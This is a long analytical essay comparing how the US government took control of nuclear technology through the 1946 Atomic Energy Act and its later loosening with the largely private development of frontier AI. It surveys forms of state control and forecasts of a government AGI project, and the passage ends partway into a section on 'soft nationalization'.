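# Why governments took control of nuclear weapons but not of advanced AI, and the case for state involvement

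## What state control means, and who builds advanced AI now

Governments have treated nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in nearly opposite ways. The United States government built the atomic bomb itself. Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the country, meaning uranium or plutonium able to sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. The Commission could distribute some for research or medical treatment, but under the Act "no person shall have any title in or to any fissionable material". Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time, has no such owner. A handful of private companies build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and in 2026 they still mostly choose what to train and when to release it.

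Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI resets geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". Yet he does not conclude that the state should own it. For now he wants rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, with the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model. He allows that the most powerful systems may before long look more like weaponizable nuclear material and call for harsher measures. Whether his position is sensible depends partly on what state control means, since it can take many forms, some much stronger than others.

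### Eight forms of control

A state can control a technology without owning any of it. The forms of control below run roughly from weaker to stronger. Several examples come from the 1946 Act, because Congress used most of these forms in that law.

1. Regulation leaves a company in private hands and tells it what it must or must not do. California's SB 53, which passed in 2025 with Anthropic's support, is what Amodei calls transparency legislation: its purpose is to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents.
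2. Purchasing gives the state a customer's influence. In 1946 the US Congress let the Commission guarantee prices for uranium and other raw materials that reached it within a set time, which gave private prospectors a reason to go looking.
3. A shareholding makes the state a part-owner. Washington has taken a stake in the chip maker Intel, as Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated the idea that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. A golden share is a small or symbolic holding that carries a veto over named company decisions.
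4. Compulsory orders oblige a company to do particular work for the state. Under the Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and can direct the supply of critical goods. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, observes that a government could use it to claim the computing power that frontier training needs, which would shut private developers out without taking a single share from them. Lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.
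5. In a public-private partnership the state and companies pool resources. The IndiaAI Mission offers domestic developers public money and access to computing, and Kalash mentions reports that the Indian government may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return.
6. In a state project the government funds and directs the work, whether its own staff or contractors carry it out. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs, is the standard example.
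7. Full ownership puts the assets themselves in the state's name. The 1946 Act made the Commission the exclusive owner of every plant able to produce enough fissile material for a bomb within a reasonable time.
8. A legal monopoly forbids anyone else to enter the field. Under the same Act, a company that had found a cheaper way to enrich uranium could not have built a plant of its own to do it on that scale.

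A government can own an AI company without having a monopoly on advanced AI. If the US government bought OpenAI, Google could still train models, and only a law against private training would stop it. The order of the list is also not strict, because a licensing rule that lets an agency refuse any release constrains a company more than a government that owns 5 percent of its shares and never votes them.

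The labels are also imprecise. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* calls Stargate, a $500 billion venture that President Donald Trump unveiled days into his second term, "public-private". But the only state among the backers it names is a foreign one, the United Arab Emirates, which owns the investment firm MGX. The others are OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle.

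"Nationalization" is the most loosely used of these terms. Kalash counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases, export controls and security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. By that test, most arms makers and many farmers would also count as nationalized. The word is clearer if it refers only to the transfer of a private company or industry into state ownership. "Soft nationalization" can then mean growing state control over companies that stay in private hands, through any mix of contracts, orders, vetoes and shares.

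### How a frontier model is made, and by whom

To control frontier AI, a state would need a hold on the things that go into it, and these are in several different hands.

Building advanced AI starts with specialised chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Google also designs its own. The processing power these chips provide is called compute.

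The chips then go into a data centre, one or more buildings that supply tens of thousands of chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Google and Meta build their own data centres, while other developers rent, sometimes from a rival. Anthropic, for example, is a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

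Training a model is a very long calculation that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. The developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of words, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train the model on worked examples and reward it for completing tasks. This turns a text predictor into a model that can write a program or hold a useful conversation.

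An order that President Joe Biden issued in 2023 applied to AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a recent high-end AI chip, would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips, running without pause, would need just under four months. Frontier training therefore takes many thousands of advanced chips, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes.

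Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Developers normally keep the file secret and sell access to the model over the internet, but some publish their weights, and nobody can then recall the copies.

Keeping the file secret is hard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing weights unless their government helps them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing them, which would give Beijing fuller access to American models than Washington has. He gives no evidence for this in that piece, so it should count for less than the RAND finding.

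The developers also decide when to train and how fast. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the main reasons were to tighten security around its weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own precaution. Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

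The two companies disagree about who should enforce such limits. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's limits would rest on an agreement among developers and give governments no specific role. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed outside testers to have the power to block training or release. OpenAI's position is slightly at odds with what Altman had told the United Nations Security Council in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) quotes him as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions.

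A government that wanted control of advanced AI would therefore have to secure the chips (made largely abroad), the data centres and their power supply, the model weights, and the cooperation of the people who know how to train the models. Taking over one company would not provide all of these. If the US government acquired Anthropic, it would get the weights and become the researchers' employer, but it would still rent computing capacity from Elon Musk.

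### What governments have done, will do and should do

People who argue about AI and the state often conflate what governments have done, what they will do, and what they should do. Answering one of these questions settles less about the others than people tend to assume.

How much state control exists depends on which forms of control one counts. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025 that development was happening in the private sector with very little oversight. The only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development had been Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to notify the government of very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests, but did not specify which tests to perform. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Kalash's claim that nationalization has begun came ten months after Hastings-Woodhouse's assessment and uses a far wider definition,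 so both can be right. In September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed an AI accord. It is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, know of no credible scenario in which light regulation of private developers stays stable for long. They expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic weight. But they advise against a US national project, because they think it carries a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI, and of some harmful regime becoming permanent.

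Popular demand is also a poor guide to what the government will do. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But a law that the president opposes needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives, and Wiblin thinks those numbers are hard to reach even after the Democrats' large gains in the November 2026 elections.

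Writers disagree sharply about what governments should do. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left in the hands of oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such demands as a familiar reaction, arguing that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a centralised US programme while taking no position on whether such a programme is likely or wise.

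### Candidate explanations for the reluctance

If AI matters as much as its makers claim, we need to explain why governments have not taken control of it. The following sections examine the evidence on nine possible explanations, several of which may be true at once. Some would last longer than others, because a government can hire the experts it lacks but cannot make a technology less widely useful.

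- The companies got there first. Private developers had working systems and paying customers before most officials took the subject seriously. To people who judged AI by what it could do at the time, Amodei recalls, it looked like the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency.
- The cost is too high. Stargate alone carried a headline figure of $500 billion, and a state that owned the industry would have to find such sums itself.
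- Governments lack the skills. Most of the people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies.
- The law stands in the way. Constitutions and statutes limit what a government may take or command, and usually make it pay.
- Civilian use is too broad. AI is a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, finds uses across most of the economy, so a state that owned it would have a hand in nearly every business.
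- Officials believe that markets do better. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that competition and liability already give developers reason enough to be careful, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang that existing liability law should come before any new rules, as TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026) reports.
- Rivalry with other states discourages interference. Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition, according to Associated Press, and has bristled at anything that might hinder it.
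- The industry influences the rules. Analysts and former government evaluators believe that Anthropic and OpenAI are trying, through their public warnings, to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).
- Those in power feel no emergency. Congress passed the 1946 Act within a year of Hiroshima. Trump, by contrast, dismissed the warnings of September 2026 as exaggerated, as NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'* records.

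## How the United States government came to own nuclear technology, and what it later released

Congress moved quickly once the bomb existed. Interesting the government in building one had taken a good deal longer.

### From a laboratory result to an official programme

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, splits a uranium nucleus and releases part of its energy. Hahn published almost at once, despite his worries about the Nazi government. The philosopher Toby Ord traces what followed in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

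Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in Britain, had already conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, in which each reaction frees neutrons that set off more than one further reaction. He transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. When news of fission broke in January 1939, he wanted to ask the two physicists most likely to have the same idea, Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each worked out the possibility independently within about a week.

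Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish but failed to persuade the French. Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* in March and April 1939, and their second paper showed that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. On 29 April the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions. German officials and scientists met secretly that day to discuss fission, and a secret project in the war office followed immediately.

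Szilard kept trying, and he persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor, where it slows neutrons down so that they split more nuclei. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and never found their mistake. They had to rely on heavy water, a scarce substitute, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their supply in Norway. It is doubtful that Szilard's secrecy deserves credit for this, because Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed. The secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names stopped appearing in the journals.

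The secrecy was voluntary at first, and the government was slow to take over. Albert Einstein signed a letter of warning to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. It reached Roosevelt in October, and he set up a Uranium Committee, which Ord describes as badly run and short of resources. The programme spent about $15 million in its first three years. For two of those years, the Americans did not consider a uranium bomb that relies on fast neutrons, which is the kind that would work. In a bomb that relies on slow neutrons, the uranium heats up and flies apart before much of it has reacted.

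They learned this from the British. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in England, had realised how little uranium a bomb might need and told the British government in a secret memorandum. A British committee code-named MAUD developed the idea and sent its report to Washington in 1941, but received no reply. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew over to find out why. He found that Lyman Briggs, the head of the American committee, had filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant then briefed Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist in California, and both men pressed the case in Washington.

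The United States entered the war that December. In September 1942 the army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, in charge of the bomb and obtained a high-priority claim on scarce wartime materials for it. Over the next three years the government spent more than a hundred times what it had spent in the previous three. That increase took war, fear of Germany, and a few scientists who kept pressing the matter. War and fear alone had not been enough in 1940, when both were already present in Europe.

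### The army, the universities and the contractors

The army ran the Manhattan Project through the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name. Groves controlled the money, the sites and the security. Universities supplied most of the leading scientists. The University of California managed Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where Oppenheimer's staff designed the bombs, and the University of Chicago housed Fermi's team, which built the first working reactor.

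Private companies built and ran the factories. The chemical company DuPont operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran the two main uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The government owned the plants and everything they produced.

In June 1944, when the project was at its peak, its contractors employed a little over 125,000 people, close to one in every thousand people in the country. Several thousand soldiers also worked on it. Conditions were bad and many workers soon left, so around half a million people worked on the project at some point. Although it is the standard example of a state project, private contractors employed most of the people who did the work.

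Most of these people were making bomb material or building the plants to make it. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so no chemical process can separate the two. The plants at Oak Ridge had to separate them by their tiny difference in weight, on an enormous scale. Nobody knew which method would work best, so the army paid for several at once. Reactors at Hanford instead turned some uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element, which chemists could then extract. Plutonium was cheaper to make but much harder to turn into a bomb.

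Ord puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. About four-fifths went to the two sites that produced fissile material, Oak Ridge (60 percent) and Hanford (20 percent), and 4 percent went to Los Alamos. Roughly two-thirds of the total went on construction.

In 1944, its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project used about 0.4 percent of American economic output. That was a lot for a single weapon that might not work, but the whole project cost only as much as nine days of the war, and the United States spent nearly three times that amount on military clothing.

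The cost breakdown also shows how a government could control the technology. By the end of the war, thousands of scientists understood much of how a bomb worked, but none of them could have built one without material produced in a vast plant. A law that controlled plants and materials could therefore control the bomb, even if some of the knowledge got out.

Some nuclear information did become public, partly on purpose. Three days after the army bombed Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, a public account of the project. Groves had commissioned it because he expected his scientists to disperse and talk. The report would establish what they could discuss, so that prosecutors could pursue anyone who disclosed more. The first edition accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can make a reactor stall, and the army removed the sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared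 the two editions sentence by sentence and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

### The fight over who should be in charge

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, began to sketch a peacetime law in 1944. Two War Department lawyers turned their ideas into the May-Johnson bill, named after its sponsors, which reached Congress in October 1945. It proposed a part-time commission and a powerful full-time administrator, who could be a serving military officer. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules would have risked ten years in prison.

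Many of the project's scientists were furious. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, some were "convinced that nationalization of atomic research would be a fatal error" and talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. The word "nationalization" is a little misleading, because the scientists chiefly feared military control and secrecy in their own research. Most backed a rival bill that also gave the state ownership of fissile material.

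Senator Brien McMahon introduced that rival bill in December 1945. It replaced the part-time commissioners with five full-time civilians and originally allowed scientists considerable freedom. McMahon presented the choice as one between military and civilian control. This was politically effective but only partly fair, since the May-Johnson bill had also provided for civilian control.

In February 1946, the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of a spy ring. Groves privately told senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. Conservative members of Congress then made McMahon's bill stricter, and its section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Senator Arthur Vandenberg secured a military committee that could advise the commission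 and object to its decisions.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 1 June, and the House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August. The scientists had won a civilian commission but lost badly on secrecy, where the maximum penalty had risen from ten years in prison to death.

Hardly anyone in these debates argued for private nuclear power. The main exception was a dispute over patents. *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes an account by Byron Miller, who helped write the law. Opponents called the patent clauses "socialistic" and a threat to free enterprise. Senator Eugene Millikin defended them on the grounds that they protected secrecy and that taxpayers had paid for the entire field. Taxpayers had paid for Oak Ridge and Hanford, though not for the uranium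 research of the 1930s.

### What the 1946 Act contained

The Act gave the new Atomic Energy Commission the fissile material and the large plants that made it. The government was to compensate owners of existing material, and an owner who thought the sum too low could take half of it and sue for the rest. Sixty days after the law took effect, it became a crime to possess fissile material without the Commission's permission or to help produce it abroad.

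Landowners could still mine uranium and sell it, but for nearly twenty years the Commission was the only lawful buyer. Anyone who transferred more than a trivial amount of ore needed a licence, and the government reserved the uranium under public land for itself.

The government owned the plants, but companies could still run them, as they had during the war. The US Congress let the Commission hire contractors, including the wartime ones, provided that they accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. The Commission could also pay universities and companies for research.

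Only the Commission could make atomic bombs, unless the president permitted the armed forces to make them. The Commission needed the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The president also decided when the armed forces received bombs.

The Commission could license civilian uses of atomic energy after a report to Congress and a ninety-day wait. But it could not license any activity that also produced fissile material, except for certain research. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so no company could own a nuclear power station, although the Act did not mention power stations by name.

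Congress also controlled information. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Everything in the category was secret unless the Commission decided otherwise. Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. A professor with no government connection could therefore create a state secret through her own research. Lawyers later called this "born secret", and the courts have rarely tested it. Contractors also had to keep their staff away from such data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated each person's character, associations and loyalty.

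Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. Congress revoked existing patents of this kind, compensated their owners, and required inventors to report new discoveries to the Commission. Patents for civilian uses remained valid, but the Commission could make their owners license them to others for a reasonable royalty.

Anyone who owned a production plant without authorisation faced up to five years in prison. Someone who leaked Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it.

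Congress set some checks on these powers. The president appointed the five commissioners, the Senate had to confirm them, and none could hold another job. The military's liaison committee could appeal a decision to the president through the secretaries of war and the navy. A Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives had a right to know everything the Commission was doing, and neither party could hold more than five of either chamber's nine seats.

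James Newman, who helped to draft the Act and wrote *The Control of Atomic Energy* (1948) with Miller, called atomic energy an "island of socialism in the midst of a free enterprise economy". The phrase still appears in a history from Idaho National Laboratory, a government reactor research centre. Yet the Act's declared aims included "strengthening free competition in private enterprise". Congress also stated in the first section that the law would need revision from time to time, because nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society.

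### International ownership, and a British parallel

For a few months in 1946 the American government proposed to give up national ownership. David Lilienthal, later the first chairman of the Commission, led a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer and the business executive Chester Barnard. Their plan, *A Report on the international control of atomic energy* (1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson of the State Department. The consultants thought that inspectors could not reliably police rival national programmes, because the same materials and plants served both power and bombs. They therefore proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, starting with the uranium mines.

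Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet government wanted a ban on atomic bombs first, while the Americans intended to keep theirs until the controls were working. The Soviets also wanted each nation to own its reactors, subject to international safeguards, and the Americans refused. The talks produced no agreement, although Congress had prepared for one by writing the 1946 Act so that any clause that conflicted with a later treaty would lapse.

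Britain also put nuclear technology under national control. The American secrecy rules of 1946 cut the British off from nuclear information, despite wartime promises to share it. McMahon later told Winston Churchill that Congress would never have passed the American Act if it had known of those promises. Britain then built its own bomb, under an Atomic Energy Act that Parliament passed in November 1946. The British Act let the Minister of Supply license the production of atomic energy, restrict the disclosure of information about plants, and compel owners to sell him uranium and equipment. The minister could take what he needed, whereas in the United States the Commission automatically owned all fissile material.

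In the same year Parliament nationalised the Bank of England and the coal mines, so state control of atomic energy seemed far less unusual in London than in Washington. The two governments had very different views of public ownership but reached much the same result, which suggests that ideology was not the main cause. This evidence is limited, however, because the British had worked on the Manhattan Project and their decision was not fully independent of the American one.

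### What Congress later released

The state monopoly over civilian nuclear technology was fairly short, though accounts of the nuclear precedent often stop in 1946. By 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower was promoting peaceful uses of the atom, and Congress was holding hearings on private nuclear power. Eisenhower's attorney general, Herbert Brownell, explained the change in a speech (U.S. Department of Justice, 1957), saying that Congress had written the first nuclear law when "fear of the atom's destructive force wholly overshadowed its promise of commercial use".

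Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, a private company could build and own a reactor if the Commission gave it a licence. A commercial licence could last up to forty years. The Commission could issue one only after finding that the type of reactor had practical value for industry, but it could license demonstration reactors earlier. Companies under foreign control could not apply.

For ten years, an American company could own a nuclear power station, but the government still owned the uranium that fueled it. An electricity company leased the uranium, paid for what its reactor consumed, and handed over the plutonium the reactor produced, for which the government paid what the Commission judged a fair price.

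Companies were slow to invest in reactors even after the government gave up its monopoly on them. Coal was cheap, and accidents at several research reactors had made companies afraid of ruinous claims for damages. They would not invest until the state took on some of the risk, so Congress capped their liability in 1957.

The U.S. Congress (1964) repealed the clause that had made all fissile material government property, so licensed companies could now own it. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, said that compulsory federal ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". After June 1973 companies had to own the fuel for their commercial reactors, because the Commission could no longer lease it to them.

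The government kept control over fissile material even after companies could own it. A company needed a licence to own or transfer the material, and the Commission could requisition it, with compensation. The government also kept its enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium. From 1969 companies could pay to have their own uranium enriched at these plants. The government did not privatise the enrichment business until 1998.

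| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act | 1964 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | State only | State only | State only |
| Large plants for making fissile material | State ownership | State ownership, except for licensed plants | No change |
| Power reactors | No private ownership | Private ownership under licence | Private ownership under licence |
| Reactor fuel | State ownership | State ownership, with leases to companies | Private ownership under licence |

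The government gave up its monopoly on reactors but kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress again barred everyone else from making or owning them. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the rules on manufacture and custody barely changed that year. From Eisenhower's time the armed forces held nearly all the bombs that the Commission made, but could not use one without the president's authority.

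The Commission lasted until 1975. Critics had come to believe that one agency could not both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

### The conditions of the 1940s

Ord warns against using the bomb as a guide to other technologies. Several conditions that made state control easy in the 1940s were specific to that time.

The war was the most obvious factor. It made a $1.83 billion gamble look small and gave the army priority for labour and materials. It also let the government build an entire industry and have the plants running before a public debate about who should own it began in October 1945.

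The American and British programmes also began largely because their founders dreaded a German bomb. This fear counted for more than evidence. The Allies did surprisingly little spying to find out how close the Germans were, and the German team never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. By the time Congress voted, Germany had lost the war, but the Gouzenko affair had made the Soviet Union the new rival to fear.

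In 1946 the only large proven use of nuclear technology was military. The US Congress called the bomb's significance for war "evident" and said that the civilian effects of atomic energy "cannot now be determined". The Commission was allowed to distribute radioactive materials from reactors for medicine and research, but nobody was selling nuclear electricity. Excluding private companies therefore did little measurable harm to the economy. Congress began to let them in once commercial nuclear power looked realistic.

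Finally, the government had almost nothing to buy. The army had paid for the plants, so the 1946 Act mainly moved property from one part of the government to another. A few patent holders and owners of material had claims to compensation, but there was no nuclear industry with shareholders, customers and lobbyists to resist the change. Strictly speaking, the United States barely nationalized nuclear technology, because it built the industry itself and then kept others out. DuPont, which might have had the best claim to a future in plutonium, did not want to stay and handed Hanford over to General Electric in September 1946.

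## The prediction that a revolutionary technology draws in the state

The United States government took more than three years after the discovery of fission to put the army in charge of building a bomb. Some writers expect officials to follow a similar course with AI, first neglecting it, then grasping its power, then taking control of it. This forecast could be right even if state control would be a disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* that the state has had a small role in AI, unlike in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. On this view, Washington may want more control as it learns what AI means for national security.

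### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known version of this prediction is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had fired him that April. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He launched the essay alongside his new investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, so he had a financial stake in the idea that AGI was close.

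He makes his forecast about the state in the chapter *IV. The Project*. He describes his main claim there as "not normative, but descriptive", and calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence.

He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington would turn sombre, and officials would start to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Sometime between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure location and a government project would be under way. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year, would begin by 2028 or 2029. Superintelligence would follow by 2030.

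Aschenbrenner predicts a state project, with or without state ownership. He thinks the developers might end up like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons for the Department of Defense. They might merge more or less voluntarily and form a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government, with Congress providing trillions of dollars for chips and power. He points out that this would still give companies a larger role than they have in nuclear weapons, where a contractor may make components but may never possess a finished bomb.

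He expects the government to keep the military uses of superintelligence permanently, and private companies to develop the civilian uses once the most dangerous period has passed, as they did with nuclear power. Boeing likewise built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

Among Aschenbrenner's reasons why a start-up could not stay in charge, security is the one he comes closest to treating as sufficient by itself. He argues that if stealing model weights became the top priority of China's intelligence services, a private company probably could not keep them out. It would need help from American intelligence agencies, extreme vetting and constant monitoring of its researchers, and physical protection for its data centres. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to the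 Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026.

He also worries about who would command the technology. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first, and thinks a chief executive should no more control it than the nuclear arsenal. An executive whose company had automated most of its staff might even overthrow the government, since few employees would be left to refuse. The army could already seize power, but laws, courts and habits, such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, have restrained it for a very long time. He says AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days.

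He also doubts that competing companies would be careful enough. Delaying a training run by three months might be wise if the safety measurements looked ambiguous, but rivals would have to agree to wait as well. He thinks regulation would be too slow because the situation would change every week and the decisions would resemble those of a war. A government would also have to defend data centres against sabotage and stop hostile states and terrorists from using superintelligence to build new weapons.

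These arguments explain why the country might need a government project, but governments often fail to do what is necessary. Aschenbrenner assumes that people in Washington will come to share his view once superintelligence is plainly a matter of national security, and he cites history in support. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national output. The government's uranium committee at first gave Fermi only $6,000, after months of waiting, but a full-scale bomb programme had begun by the end of 1941.

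Both examples show that the US government can act quickly once it is frightened, but in neither did it take over a large private industry. In 1941 there was no private nuclear weapons industry to take over, and in the pandemic the government bought its vaccines from private manufacturers.

The idea nonetheless spread well beyond San Francisco. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

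### The premises, and who denies them

Without the dates, the argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will decide which states have military and economic power.
2. Officials will come to see this in time to act on it.
3. States do not leave that kind of power in private hands.
4. It is feasible for the state to take control.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect state control of some kind. Most critics accept some of them and reject one.

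Trent Kannegieter disputes the first, or at least its timing, arguing in Lawfare that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny (Kannegieter, 2024). If AGI is decades away, there will be nothing decisive for the state to take over by 2028. The timetable would then be wrong, but this wouldn't show what states would do if AGI did arrive.

There is more reason to doubt that officials will notice in time. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company whose newest system has made its AI research ten times faster. Some national security officials have heard of intelligence explosions, but they consider China and AI-enabled weapons more pressing. A few alarmed employees do not know whom in government to contact. The scenario is fictional, so it is not evidence of how likely such a failure is, but it drew on real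 gaps. For example, the government's National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained experts, and resident inspectors at the companies.

A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, a July 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, suggests that by the time an AI system really alarms governments, control might no longer be possible because the methods, the models and enough chips would already be widespread. Closing the leading company would then gain governments a year at most. Another commenter finds it hard to believe that a government would see a human-level system working and stand aside, when officials could propose working with its developers.

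Which of them is right depends largely on whether AI can do many ordinary jobs well before it can do AI research. If the gap is several years, the economic shock would alert officials while they still had time to get hold of most of the world's advanced chips. If the same system can do both from the start, they would have almost no time.

The main text of *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* accepts that AI will be essential to military competition but denies that states must therefore own it, because most technologies with military uses, such as electricity and steel, stayed largely private. The remaining question is feasibility, and the most detailed alternative to Aschenbrenner starts there.

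### Soft nationalization

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024), published by the research group Convergence Analysis in August 2024, makes a weaker prediction. Cheng agrees that national security will pull the US government toward more control of frontier AI, but thinks full government ownership is unlikely and would come only as a last resort.

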